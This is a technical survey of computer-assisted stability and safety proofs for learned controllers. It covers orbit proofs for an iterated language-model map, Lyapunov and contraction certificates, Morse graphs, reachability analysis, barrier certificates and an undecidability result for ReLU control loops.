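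A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Normally a program picks one token and appends it to the text. Jones instead averages the embeddings of all 151,936 tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this average back as the next input, after the same prompt each time. This turns the model into a map from 896 numbers to 896 numbers. The map has two settings. The temperature controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the tokens, and the steering strength sets the size of a fixed vector that the program adds inside the network.

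The map is smooth, so the proofs avoid the kinks that ReLU units and clipping cause in controllers. For an orbit of period 8, Jones treats all eight states as unknowns, for a total of 7,168 numbers, about twice as many as in the largest pendulum proof. The program then checks that a Newton-like operator sends a small box around the candidate into itself. The box extends 2⁻⁶⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹³, to either side in each coordinate, so the calculation needs numbers with far more than the usual sixteen digits. Jones does not report the exact working precision, running time or cost in the article.

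To prove attraction, the program multiplies the enclosed derivatives around the orbit and bounds powers of the product, as in the pendulum example. For two other orbits, of periods 2 and 3, the bounds on the first and second powers were too large to prove attraction, but those on the fourth and eighth were small enough. The eighth-power bounds were 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ for the period-2 orbit and 1.091 × 10⁻³ for the period-3 orbit. Taking eighth roots shows that every multiplier has size below 0.11 for the period-2 orbit and below 0.43 for the period-3 orbit.

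Each step of the period-8 orbit stretches some direction by a factor of between 1.2 and 21, so looking at single steps would be misleading. Over the whole cycle, every direction shrinks because later steps contract what earlier ones stretched.

Jones also proves that above a certain temperature the map is a contraction on all its possible states, so by the Banach theorem every starting state converges to a single fixed point. The same problem weakens this result, because the proof assumes the worst possible stretching at every step. The temperature threshold it gives is at least 2,700, while the chaotic behaviour in unsteered runs ends at about 1.9.

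In a separate experiment, Jones ran the loop twice at each of 384 settings. Between the two runs, he changed only how the processor grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding. The runs stayed within 1 percent of each other for all 1,500 steps at 182 of the 192 settings with periodic behaviour, and separated at 190 of the 192 chaotic settings. These simulations are not proofs, but they fit the theory, since an attracting orbit shrinks a small error and chaotic motion magnifies it.

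The proofs depend on the software as well as the mathematics. A second program rechecked the final inequalities in exact arithmetic, but the large matrix calculations were run only once. The proofs also assume that the interval-arithmetic libraries work correctly.

The period-2 and period-3 orbits both exist and attract at exactly the same temperature and steering strength, so a proof that one orbit attracts does not show what happens to states that start farther away. When the most probable token is read at each step, one orbit repeats "is it" and the other repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". Jones proved convergence to the period-2 orbit only from within 2⁻⁶⁸¹, about 10⁻²⁰⁵, of its computed position, and to the period-3 orbit only from within 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. In ordinary simulation, the loop's standard starting state leads to the period-2 orbit, but the proofs do not cover that state.

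## Proving that a whole region of starting states is safe

The enclosure of an orbit can sometimes serve as a region of attraction. For the period-2 orbit of x → 3.2x(1 − x), the attraction proof bounded the slope of the two-step map between −0.0645 and 0.3145 on the whole interval from 0.4949 to 0.5251, so the map shrinks distances in that interval to less than a third. The two-step map also sends the interval into itself, so by the Banach theorem every starting state in the interval converges to the orbit. The proven region is only about 0.03 wide, although almost every starting state between 0 and 1 converges to the same orbit.

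Researchers use two tools to cover a larger region of starting states. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls at every step. A contraction metric measures distance so that the closed-loop map brings any two states closer together. Both work for an orbit of period p if one treats p steps as a single step, but most published work uses them for a fixed target such as an upright pole.

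### A function that falls at every step

A function V is a Lyapunov function for a policy if it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller at the next state than at the current one. For the made-up pendulum policy, the squared distance from upright fails this test, as the step from (0.1, 0) showed earlier. This function works instead:

V = 15θ² + 1.3θω + ω²

Under explicit Euler with step size h = 0.05, the step from (θ, ω) = (0.1, 0) to (0.1, −0.0751) lowers V from 0.150 to 0.146. Near upright, V falls by about 0.41θ² + 0.43ω² at every step.

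The states with V ≤ 0.43 form an ellipse in which the torque never exceeds its limit. The angle there is at most 0.172 radians, so the difference between sin θ and θ is too small to cancel the fall in V. A trajectory that starts in the ellipse therefore stays in it. V cannot level off above zero, because the fall per step has a positive minimum outside any small neighbourhood of upright. So every trajectory that starts in the ellipse converges to upright, including those that start with the rod at rest up to 0.169 radians (9.7 degrees) from upright. The ellipse covers about 0.35 percent of the simulator's state space.

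Even if V falls throughout a box, a single step can jump out of the box to a state that nobody has checked. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) handle this with a second, larger box that contains every state reachable from the first in one step. They compute the smallest value of V in the gap between the two boxes and choose a level c below it. If a trajectory starts in the inner box with V below c, V is lower still after one step, so the next state cannot lie in the gap and must be in the inner box again.

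### A distance that shrinks

The same ellipse gives a second proof. If we define the distance between two states x and y as the square root of V(x − y), one step shrinks the distance between any two states in the ellipse by at least 1.3 percent. The closed-loop map also sends the ellipse into itself, so it is a contraction there with α = 0.987. Here the Banach theorem applies to the motion of the pendulum rather than to a Newton-like operator. It follows that the ellipse contains exactly one fixed point and no cycles of longer period, and that every trajectory starting in the ellipse converges to the fixed point. The guaranteed speed is pessimistic, because α = 0.987 means that reducing the distance a thousandfold takes at most about 530 steps, while the multipliers at upright, which have size 0.86, give about 46.

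One fixed formula for distance rarely works over a large region. A contraction metric therefore lets the formula vary from place to place. It assigns to each state x a positive definite matrix M(x), and the squared length of a small displacement δ at x is δᵀM(x)δ. The closed-loop map f contracts if

Df(x)ᵀ M(f(x)) Df(x) ≤ α² M(x)

for every x in the region, with one α below 1. The inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. The distance between two states is then the length of the shortest path between them, so the region must contain such paths.

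Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, explain how Banach's theorem applies to continuous-time systems. If the system never leaves the region, and the region is complete and contains the shortest path between any two of its states, then the map that advances the state by a fixed time is a contraction, so the theorem applies.

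A Lyapunov function compares each state with a target that must be known in advance. A contraction metric instead compares all pairs of states, so its conditions are harder to satisfy, but the target need not be known. It also suits a drone that has to follow a moving reference, since the drone's path and the reference are two trajectories that converge.

### Checking every state in a box

The computer divides the region into small boxes, or cells, because it cannot test infinitely many states one at a time. It then computes an upper bound on the change in V over each cell. If the bound is negative, every state in the cell passes. If not, the computer splits the cell and tests the smaller cells.

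Plain interval arithmetic can supply these bounds but loses precision at every layer of a network. Linear bound propagation loses less because it encloses each output between two linear functions of the input. Ledesma Martin and Pauli combine such bounds with mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU unit exactly with an on-off variable. A unit that is certain to stay on, or to stay off, throughout the cell needs no variable. Neural-network verifiers generally use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so their results are a little weaker than orbit proofs, which account for every rounding error.

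The way one writes a condition can decide whether it passes. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example with a between 0.5 and 1, r between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. Contraction requires the following expression never to be positive:

2a(r + a(J + 0.5))

Interval arithmetic bounds the expression between −5 and 0, which proves the claim. If the expression is multiplied out first, the dependency problem widens the bounds to −5.75 and 1.5, and the proof fails.

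A contraction check also has to bound the eigenvalues of a matrix whose entries are intervals. With ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries, and testing every combination of their endpoints would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ cases, more than 10³⁰. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem that reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases, which a graphics processor can check in parallel.

Lyapunov proofs have difficulty at the target because V does not change there. The cell containing the target can never pass, and in neighbouring cells V decreases too little for the bounds to detect. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small ball around the target and acknowledge that their proof therefore does not establish convergence to the target itself. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, close this gap by checking the outer region with an interval-based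 solver and the inner ball through the linearized system.

### Why the value function is not enough

Reinforcement learning already works with a function of the state that resembles V. This is the value function, the total future cost (or reward) under the policy, discounted by a factor g per step. It satisfies

V(x) = cost now + g·V(next state).

Rearranging this shows that V falls at a step only if the current cost exceeds (1 − g)V(x). Even an optimal controller can violate this condition.

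For example, let the next state be 2x + u and the cost x² + u². The lowest possible total cost has the form px², so the best u minimizes u² + gp(2x + u)². This gives

u = −2gp·x/(1 + gp)

next state = 2x/(1 + gp)

gp² + (1 − 5g)p − 1 = 0

The state shrinks only if gp is above 1, which requires g above 1/3. At g = 0.2, p is √5 and the optimal control is u = −0.618x, so the state grows by a factor of 1.38 at every step. The control u = −2x would bring the state to zero in one step, but its total cost is 5x², compared with 2.24x² for the optimal control. Along the optimal path, the cost grows by a factor of 1.91 per step while the discount weight falls by a factor of 5, so the discounted total stays small.

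At a more typical discount factor of 0.99, the optimal controller for this system is stable and shrinks the state to 0.39 of its previous size at each step. But the discount factor needed for stability depends on the system, and training rarely finds the exact optimum.

### Certifying 39 trained policies

If g = 1, the condition holds automatically, because V falls at each step by exactly that step's cost. For the map x → x/2 with cost x², the total is x² + x²/4 + …, or (4/3)x², and one step lowers it by x². In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) build their certificates on this undiscounted total, which they call the accumulated cost. Their cost at each step is the squared distance to the goal. If nearby states approach the goal exponentially fast, the accumulated cost is finite exactly on the region of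 attraction, so in principle its level sets can fill the whole region.

The study used 48 policies already trained to turn or move a rigid body to a goal, from three training runs of each of four standard algorithms on each of four tasks. The tasks are rotation in the plane (described by one number), rotation in space (three), position and orientation in the plane (three), and position and orientation in space (six). At each step, the policy chooses a small motion, at most 18 degrees in the rotation tasks, and the simulated body carries it out exactly.

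Training does not force a network's output to be exactly zero at the goal, and the body cannot rest there unless it is. Tariq and colleagues therefore subtract the network's output at the goal from its output everywhere, which makes the goal a fixed point. They then estimate the multipliers there and keep a policy only if the largest has size at most 0.99. Thirty-nine policies passed. The nine that failed include all six trained with the SAC and TD3 algorithms for motion in space. These six settled near the goal before the correction, but after it the goal was an unstable fixed point. The certificates apply to the corrected policies, so anyone who relies on one has to deploy the correction too.

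A neural network learns the accumulated cost V from single steps, using the equation V(x) = cost now + V(next state). Near the goal, where the decrease in V is too small to learn, Tariq and colleagues use a quadratic formula from the linearized system. They then look for states where V fails to decrease or the next state leaves the allowed ball, and set the level just below the smallest value of V at those states.

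They have a proof for rotation in the plane. The state is one angle between −157.5 and 157.5 degrees, which they cover with 16,384 cells, each about 0.02 degrees wide. Interval arithmetic shows that, from every cell that overlaps the region, the next state stays in the allowed range, and that V falls wherever the angle is more than about 4 degrees from the goal. Closer to the goal, the slope of the closed-loop map has absolute value below 1 for eight of the eleven policies, so the map is a contraction. For the other three, they prove directly that each step brings the angle closer to the goal.

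For ten of the policies, the proved region is the whole range, which contains 87.5 percent of the starting angles. For the eleventh, the proved region contains 86.03 percent, and only after Tariq and colleagues lowered the level slightly to remove a failing interval about 0.0000014 radians wide. A separate test of a million random angles had hit this interval once, though the chance of that was less than one in four.

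The three other tasks have no proof. At the same cell width, three dimensions would take about 4 × 10¹² cells and six dimensions about 2 × 10²⁵, though coarser cells might be enough. Tariq and colleagues instead test random states and search for failures by gradient ascent. They found no failures in a million fresh points on any of these systems, so with very high confidence, failing states make up at most 0.0014 percent of the ball. This is good statistical evidence, but the ball could still contain a small set of failing states.

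For 31 of the 39 policies, simple quadratic functions also covered the whole ball, to within 0.01 percentage points. For the other eight, the learned function covered a larger region. In one rotation task in space, the quadratic functions covered less than 0.01 percent of the starting states, while the learned function covered the whole ball.

### Recomputing the region after an actuator error

A worn or badly mounted actuator changes the closed-loop map even though the policy stays the same. Tariq and colleagues simulated motors that deliver between 0.5 and 1.5 times the commanded motion, and motors whose axes are off by 5 to 40 degrees. Once the error is measured, they recompute the safe region without retraining the policy.

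They screened 300 combinations of policy and error and studied the 55 in which simple quadratic functions missed at least 5 percentage points of the starts that converged in simulation. In all 55, the recomputed regions were larger than the quadratic ones, by a median of about 24 percentage points. This selection favours the new method because it excludes cases where the quadratic functions already did well, such as both pure rotation tasks, where they missed less than 1.7 points.

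In 21 of the 32 cases with misaligned axes, including all 16 at 30 or 40 degrees, the old region no longer satisfied the Lyapunov conditions, so its certificate failed. The policies still worked, since every start sampled from the old regions reached the goal.

Training and refining a new function took 2.5 to 6.7 hours per case, while estimating the region directly from long simulations took 18 to 48 minutes. Neither result is a proof in these tasks, so the learned function's main advantage is that one can check its conditions from single steps, however long the body takes to reach the goal.

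### Why some starts always remain

No amount of training would have extended these regions to every possible orientation. Suppose a body turns in the plane under a continuous policy that moves it by less than half a turn per step, and its goal, at angle 0, is stable. The policy must turn the body back when its angle is just above 0 and forward when it is just below 0. As the angle increases from just above 0 all the way round to just below 0, the motion changes continuously from backward to forward, so it must be zero at some angle in between. A body that starts at that angle stays there and never reaches the goal.

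Tariq and colleagues prove the same for rotations in any number of dimensions. They use the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem, which counts each fixed point as +1 or −1 if none of its multipliers equals 1. Deforming the map continuously does not change the total. Gradually shrinking all the policy's steps to zero deforms the closed-loop map into the identity map, for which the total equals the Euler characteristic of the space. This is 0 for rotations. A stable goal alone would give +1 or −1, so there must be another fixed point.

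This argument requires the goal to be stable. A policy that always turns the body in the same direction, slowing near the goal, brings every starting state to the goal, but the goal is unstable because a slight push past it sends the body through a full turn. The theorem also does not apply to discontinuous policies.

The theorem does not determine where the extra fixed point lies or how many starting states it affects. If it repels nearby states, almost every starting state may still reach the goal. For the planar policy whose proved region was slightly smaller, a second fixed point lies inside the allowed range. The pendulum has a similar limit in continuous time. Its angle and speed together form a cylinder, and the region of attraction of a stable state cannot cover the whole cylinder because such a region has no holes. Some starting state therefore always fails under a continuous policy.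 Under the odd formulas of Cyranka and colleagues, the rod hanging motionless is one such state.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

One can also train the policy and V together instead of certifying a finished policy. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train a small network to imitate a standard linear controller. They then train V for that controller and adjust both together, feeding states that violate the conditions back into training. On a pendulum, a controller with 177 parameters and a V with 342 passed the check at the first attempt in all five runs. Training and proof took about four minutes in total.

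The motor of this pendulum is about eight times as strong as gravity, so it can lift the rod directly, unlike the motor in Gymnasium's version. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also treat the angle as a number on a line, up to 12 radians in the training box, so a rod that is upright after a full turn has to turn back, and the topological limit does not arise. A neural V is not always better. On their second system, a vehicle that follows a circular path, a quadratic V gave an average region of 55.8 after enlargement, against 24.2 for the best neural V.

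*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) reaches higher dimensions by limiting how quickly V and its slopes can change, which tightens the bounds on each cell. It also allows for small disturbances, so it proves only that the state ends up near the target, not that it converges. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) aims for the largest possible region by enlarging the training area as the controller improves and drawing training states from both sides of the region's estimated edge.

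| Work | System | State variables | What the computer proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Cart-pole, balancing | 4 | V falls outside a small ball | 13 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | V falls outside a small level set | 21 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | V falls outside a small ball | 8 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | The state never leaves one level set | 58 hours |
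| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | V falls outside a small ball | 9.5 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Distances shrink throughout a box | 11 minutes, including training |

The times are hard to compare because the regions differ greatly in size. The cart-pole region of Wei and colleagues fills 5.4 percent of a box in which the pole leans by at most 0.4 radians, and has a volume of about 0.5. The region of Li and colleagues has a volume of about 306, roughly 330 times the previous best they report. They also trained a controller for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. It passed more than a million simulated flights, but they could neither complete a proof nor find a counterexample through a systematic search.

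A proof can also depend on a learned model of the machine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the stability of a planar quadrotor among its test problems, but replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so a successful proof applies to that network.

Harapanahalli and colleagues obtained their ten-variable result by putting the certificate into the training loss. Separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, supply the controller and the metric. At every training step, linear bound propagation computes how far the contraction condition is from holding throughout the current box. When this measure reaches zero, the condition holds throughout the box, and the program enlarges the box by one percent of its final size. The final box covers positions within 10 metres of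 zero and velocities within 5 metres per second of zero in each direction, with tilts up to 22.5 degrees. The program divides the box into 100 cells, along the two tilt angles only.

The quadrotor may leave this box, however, and the proof sets no limit on the control commands. The Banach theorem therefore does not apply to the box. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a narrower guarantee: the quadrotor converges to a reference path if a tube around that path, measured in the learned metric, lies inside the box. For a quadrotor hovering at the centre, their general bounds on the metric guarantee convergence only from starts within about 5.5 centimetres of it, if the whole error is in position. The exact metric might give a larger set, but it is hard to compute. In simulation, quadrotors that started at points throughout the box reached the reference, even when they left the box on the way.

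### Finished policy or certifiable policy?

Joint training has produced proofs for systems with up to ten state variables. It can adjust the controller wherever the proof fails and use networks that are easy to bound. But it produces a new controller, usually a small one that starts from a linear design, and the training rewards provability more than performance. The certificate does not apply to an existing policy trained to maximize return.

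Certifying a finished policy works with any training algorithm and can be repeated when the machine changes. However, the policy may have no certifiable region, as with the nine policies that failed the stability test, or may be too complicated to bound tightly. Tariq and colleagues got full proofs only for systems with one state variable.

The two approaches can be combined by fine-tuning a trained policy until it passes a verifier, though this somewhat reduces the policy's return. The deep network of Cyranka and colleagues would be a demanding test. Its cart-pole version has four state variables, which current verifiers can handle, but its layers of 400 and 300 units are far wider than the 32-neuron layers of the quadrotor controller. It also never brings the pole completely to rest in the simulators where a wobble has been proved, so a certificate there would have to show convergence to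 the wobble or to a small set around the upright position, rather than to the upright position itself.

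## Ruling out harmful behaviour everywhere else

A proof that covers a region around the target doesn't show what happens from starting states outside it. From some of those states, a trained policy may get the system stuck in harmful behaviour that no test has found. One way to rule this out is to describe everything the system could do in the long run. Another is to prove that it never enters certain bad states, without working out what it does instead. Both methods need bounds that hold for every state in a large set, so they require a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

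### From a map to a finite graph

A Morse graph summarizes all the lasting behaviour of a map. Computing one involves dividing the state space into cells and tracking only which cells can lead to which. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) brought this method to robot controllers.

For example, the map x → 1.5x − 0.5x³ on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Every positive starting state converges to 1 and every negative one to −1, while 0 repels nearby states.

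The computer first cuts the interval into cells, here six of width 0.5. It then bounds the image of each cell and draws an arrow to every cell that the image touches:

| Cell | States | Image | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 to −1 | −1 to −0.5625 | A, B |
| B | −1 to −0.5 | −1 to −0.6875 | A, B |
| C | −0.5 to 0 | −0.6875 to 0 | B, C, D |
| D | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6875 | C, D, E |
| E | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6875 to 1 | E, F |
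| F | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5625 to 1 | E, F |

Next, it merges cells that can reach each other along the arrows. This gives three blocks, AB, CD and EF, which are the nodes of the Morse graph. (In larger examples, most cells lie on no cycle and drop out at this step.) Arrows lead from CD to both of the other blocks, but none leaves AB or EF, so AB and EF each contain an attractor. A cell belongs to the region of attraction of EF if every path from it ends in EF. Here only E and F meet this condition, so every start from 0.5 to 1.5 provably ends up in an attractor in that interval.

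Every trajectory follows a path in the graph, though the graph may also contain paths that no trajectory follows. A periodic orbit of any length therefore runs through cells that lie on a cycle of arrows. The same holds for trajectories that slowly fill a circle and for chaotic motion. If all the cells on cycles lie close to the target, the graph rules out all harmful lasting behaviour on the grid, including orbits that nobody has looked for.

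The method's weakness is that it leaves some states undecided. A state that starts at 0.3 converges to 1, but the six-cell graph also contains a path from there to −1. With cells 1/128 wide, the undecided part shrinks to three cells on either side of 0, or 1.6 percent of the interval. The image of each of those cells still touches the cell itself, so the graph has an arrow from the cell to itself and a path can stay there forever. The point 0 correctly stays undecided on every grid, because a state that starts there never leaves.

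### Results for robot controllers

A program can simulate the map even if its formula is unknown. Vieira and colleagues simulate the controlled robot from each corner of a cell for a fixed time. They assume the map has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that two states end up at most L times as far apart as they started. Every point in a cell of diameter d is within d/2 of some corner, so its image lies within Ld/2 of that corner's image. The program therefore draws arrows from the cell to every cell that touches a ball of radius Ld/2 around one of the corner images.

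The tests covered controllers trained with SAC, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and controllers from classical control theory. LQR is a standard linear design, and the Corke controller is a textbook steering law. The acrobot is a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. Its hybrid controller switches from a trained policy to LQR near the target.

| System and controller | State variables | Cells | States that reach the target in simulation | Share of these found |
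|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, SAC | 2 | 65,536 | 18.6% | 98.5% |
| Pendulum, LQR | 2 | 65,536 | 38.6% | 97.5% |
| Car, SAC | 3 | 1,048,576 | 100% | 100% |
| Car, Corke | 3 | 1,048,576 | 70.7% | 86.7% |
| Car, LQR | 3 | 1,048,576 | 8.6% | 0% |
| Acrobot, hybrid | 4 | 1,048,576 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Acrobot, LQR | 4 | 1,048,576 | 100% | 96.4% |

In the first row, the trained policy brings the pendulum upright from less than a fifth of its states, partly because the motor is weak. The graph classified all but 1.25 percent of the state space. A method that trains a neural Lyapunov function found only 30 percent of the states from which the policy succeeds, and it used about fifty times as many simulation steps.

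The zero for the car under LQR is a conservative failure. This car cannot reverse, so some trajectories that start near the target leave the state space, and the target is not an attractor. The graph merged 74 percent of the state space into one recurrent block, so the method gave no answer, while the competing methods labelled some failing states as safe.

Motion that is merely slow can also produce large blocks. Under the SAC policy, a car that arrives facing the wrong way drives in a loop to correct its heading. A coarse grid showed this as a ring-shaped attractor, and a finer grid reduced it to a small one around the target. The simulated time matters for the same reason. If it is too short, every cell leads back to itself and the whole space becomes one block, but if it is too long, L grows and the balls cover too many cells. Vieira and colleagues used one second for the pendulum.

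The graph can also help repair a controller. The Corke controller worked from about 71 percent of the car's states. Vieira and colleagues chose an intermediate goal inside that region, and the original controller takes over once the car reaches it. This combination covered the whole state space.

None of these results is yet a computer proof like those for periodic orbits. In practice, Vieira and colleagues have only an estimate of L and simulate in ordinary arithmetic. When a simulator's code is available, interval arithmetic could bound the image of each cell instead. This would work even for the Landajuela controller, which has no Lipschitz constant because its torque jumps when the rod is horizontal. In cells that contain the jump, the program would use the whole range of torques from −2 to 2.

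The pendulum formulas of Cyranka and colleagues would be a good test case. Random tests can easily miss the trap around θ = 2.73. On a 256 by 256 grid, however, the trap is about five cells wide and seven tall, and a correct graph always marks those cells as recurrent.

### What it costs to cover the state space

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells along each axis, the grid has:

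| System | State variables | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10,000 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 100 million |
| Two-legged walker | 18 | 10³⁶ |

At a billion cells per second, the last grid would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years. The acrobot results already rely on a coarse grid, since a million cells in four dimensions allow only 32 along each axis on average. Halving the cell width would multiply the work by 16.

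Certificates can work with far fewer cells than Morse graphs. The contraction proof described earlier, for a quadrotor with ten state variables, used only 100 cells because it tests an inequality that can hold throughout a large cell. Building a Morse graph requires tracking where each cell goes, and a large cell has a large image, which adds many false arrows to the graph.

### High-dimensional robots in two dimensions

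A controller often confines a complicated robot to a small part of its state space. In *MORALS*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) try to exploit this by compressing the state before they build the graph. An encoder network turns each state into two numbers, and another network predicts how they change. A decoder, which rebuilds the full state, helps train both. The Morse graph describes the predicted motion in this two-dimensional latent space, and the program keeps only cells on or next to encoded data.

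They checked the predictions on trajectories that they had held back from training:

| Robot and controller | State variables | Correct among predicted successes | Found among actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 4 | 94% | 85% |
| Cart-pole, LQR | 5 | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid getting up, SAC | 67 | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube, PPO | 96 | 90% | 97% |

The hand data come from a real robot, and PPO is another standard training algorithm. A grid over 67 or 96 variables would be infeasible, so the method can handle far more variables than a grid could.

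The scores for the two large robots are less impressive than they look, because those controllers succeed from 80 to 90 percent of starts. With three latent dimensions instead of two, the method labelled every humanoid start a success, and 89 percent of those labels were correct. If 890 of 1,000 starts succeed, the two-dimensional version's scores mean that it correctly labels about 810 of them as successes, but it also labels about 80 of the 110 failures as successes and identifies only about 30. The pendulum result is more informative, since LQR succeeds there from at most 35 percent of starts.

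A larger L makes the graph more conservative, but this hardly helped with the humanoid. With four times the original L, the method found only 48 percent of the actual successes, and the share of correct predictions rose by one percentage point. The errors apparently come mostly from the compression, which the balls around the images do not account for. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated region is not conservative, so it may contain states that lead to failure. They also restarted any training run that produced fewer than two attractors, which assumes the system has at least one attractor for success and one for failure.

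*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the robot's state with camera images. It encodes short sequences of frames because a single image does not show speed. The paper describes the resulting regions as a formal guarantee, but at best that guarantee applies to the learned latent motion. Its definition of a region is also weaker, because it includes a cell if some path leads from it to the attractor, whereas *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025) requires all the cell's possible successors to end up there. In the six-cell example, the weaker definition would assign cells C and D to both attractors.

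A recent theorem gives a condition under which a latent result does carry over. It concerns attracting blocks, which are closed sets that the map sends strictly inside themselves. Let f be the true map, E the encoder, g the latent map and N an attracting block of g. The tolerance τ of N is the largest margin by which g(N) stays inside N. Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, prove that the states encoded into N form an attracting block of f if, for some number ρ below τ,

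distance between g(E(x)) and E(f(x)) ≤ ρ for every state x with E(x) in N.

The proof starts with a state x whose encoding E(x) lies in N. Then g(E(x)) lies in g(N). The encoding of the true next state is less than τ away from g(E(x)), so it is still inside N.

The condition must hold for every state x, so checking it means returning to the high-dimensional space that the encoder was meant to avoid. Bailon and colleagues call the condition impossible or intractable to check in practice, and present their computations as a numerical method. Their examples are population models and a differential equation, and include no controllers.

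In a population model with three variables, the latent graph had three attractors, but a direct computation had found only two. The cells were less than 0.001 wide and the prediction error was much larger, so the grid captured details of the latent map that were smaller than the map's error. Merging nodes of the graph or using coarser cells removed the mismatch but did not settle whether the third attractor exists. The condition is also stricter than necessary. In another example, the latent graph recovered the expected attractors even though sampled errors violated it.

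### Proving avoidance without describing the dynamics

Often a user only needs to know that the cart stays on the track or the drone misses the wall. Reachability analysis tries to prove this for a set of starts and a fixed number of steps. It begins with the set R₀ of all starting states and computes

Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ),

the set of all states that the system can occupy one step later. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, state the usual goal: the last set must lie inside the target, and no earlier set may touch an obstacle. A computer rarely finds these sets exactly, so it computes larger sets that contain them. If the larger sets pass, so do the exact ones.

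The excess can grow quickly because of the wrapping effect. Suppose the made-up pendulum policy runs near upright under explicit Euler with h = 0.05, and the angle and speed both start within 0.01 of zero. If the program stores only a box after each step, the box after 20 steps allows angles up to 5.6 times the starting bound, even though every actual angle has shrunk to less than 4 percent of that bound. A verifier using such boxes would soon report a possible fall that cannot happen.

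Better methods track how the control depends on the state. Everett and colleagues apply linear bound propagation to the network, then optimize over the whole set of current states, and they also split the starting set into pieces. Compared with the previous best method, this cut the excess by a factor of 5 and the computing time by a factor of 150. One of their examples has 270 state variables, too many for any grid to cover. The basic method assumes a linear machine, with extensions for control limits and polynomial terms.

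Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead solves a partial differential equation to find the set of states that lead to failure. It handles strongly nonlinear systems, but Aladin and colleagues note that the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies it to controllers with inexact state information.

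A reachability proof over 200 steps does not rule out a crash at step 201. The proof extends to all time if some later set Rₙ fits inside the initial set R₀, because every later state then stays within the sets already computed.

Barrier certificates cover unlimited time directly. A barrier certificate is a function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is above 0 at every bad state.
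- If B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step.

A system that starts with B at or below 0 can then never reach a bad state. For example, the ellipse from the previous section is the region where B = 15θ² + 1.3θω + ω² − 0.43 is at or below 0. A rod that starts in the ellipse never leans more than 0.2 radians, because the largest angle in the ellipse is 0.172 radians.

Unlike a Lyapunov function, the barrier function B need not decrease at every step, and the proof needs no target state. This suits the deep network controller of Cyranka and colleagues, under which the pole never comes to rest but keeps rocking. A barrier function could prove that the pole stays within 0.1 radians of upright from every starting state in a set. But someone has to find B, and a failed search does not show whether the pole stays within that range.

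Some of the Lyapunov results in the previous section also hold for unlimited time, because they confine the system to a level set. The slowest of them, for a planar quadrotor with six state variables, took 58 hours. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) refers readers to the reports of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition on neural-network control systems, for a survey of current reachability tools.

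If no proof succeeds, engineers can change the system by adding a shield, a program that restricts the policy's actions so that a stated safety rule always holds. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the use of shields in both training and deployment. The guarantee then applies to the policy and shield together, which have a different closed-loop map from the policy alone.

### No program can decide every case

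Better software will not remove every failure of these methods. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann study systems in which a ReLU network controls a machine in discrete steps. They prove that no program can correctly determine, for every such system, whether some state in a given starting set ever leads to a given target set, such as a set of bad states.

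The result holds even for a machine that takes the control command as its new state. The network needs only three inputs and outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and there is only one starting state.

The proof uses the network to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple program that stores two whole numbers (the counters) and its current line number. The program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, and no program can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops.

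A ReLU network can carry out one step of this machine because it can test the line number. Writing r(z) for the larger of z and 0, the expression

r( r(n − k + 1) − 2r(n − k) )

equals 1 if the line number n is k, and 0 for every other whole number. The network uses these tests to switch on the right instruction. Repeating the control loop then runs the program, which stops exactly when the state reaches the target set.

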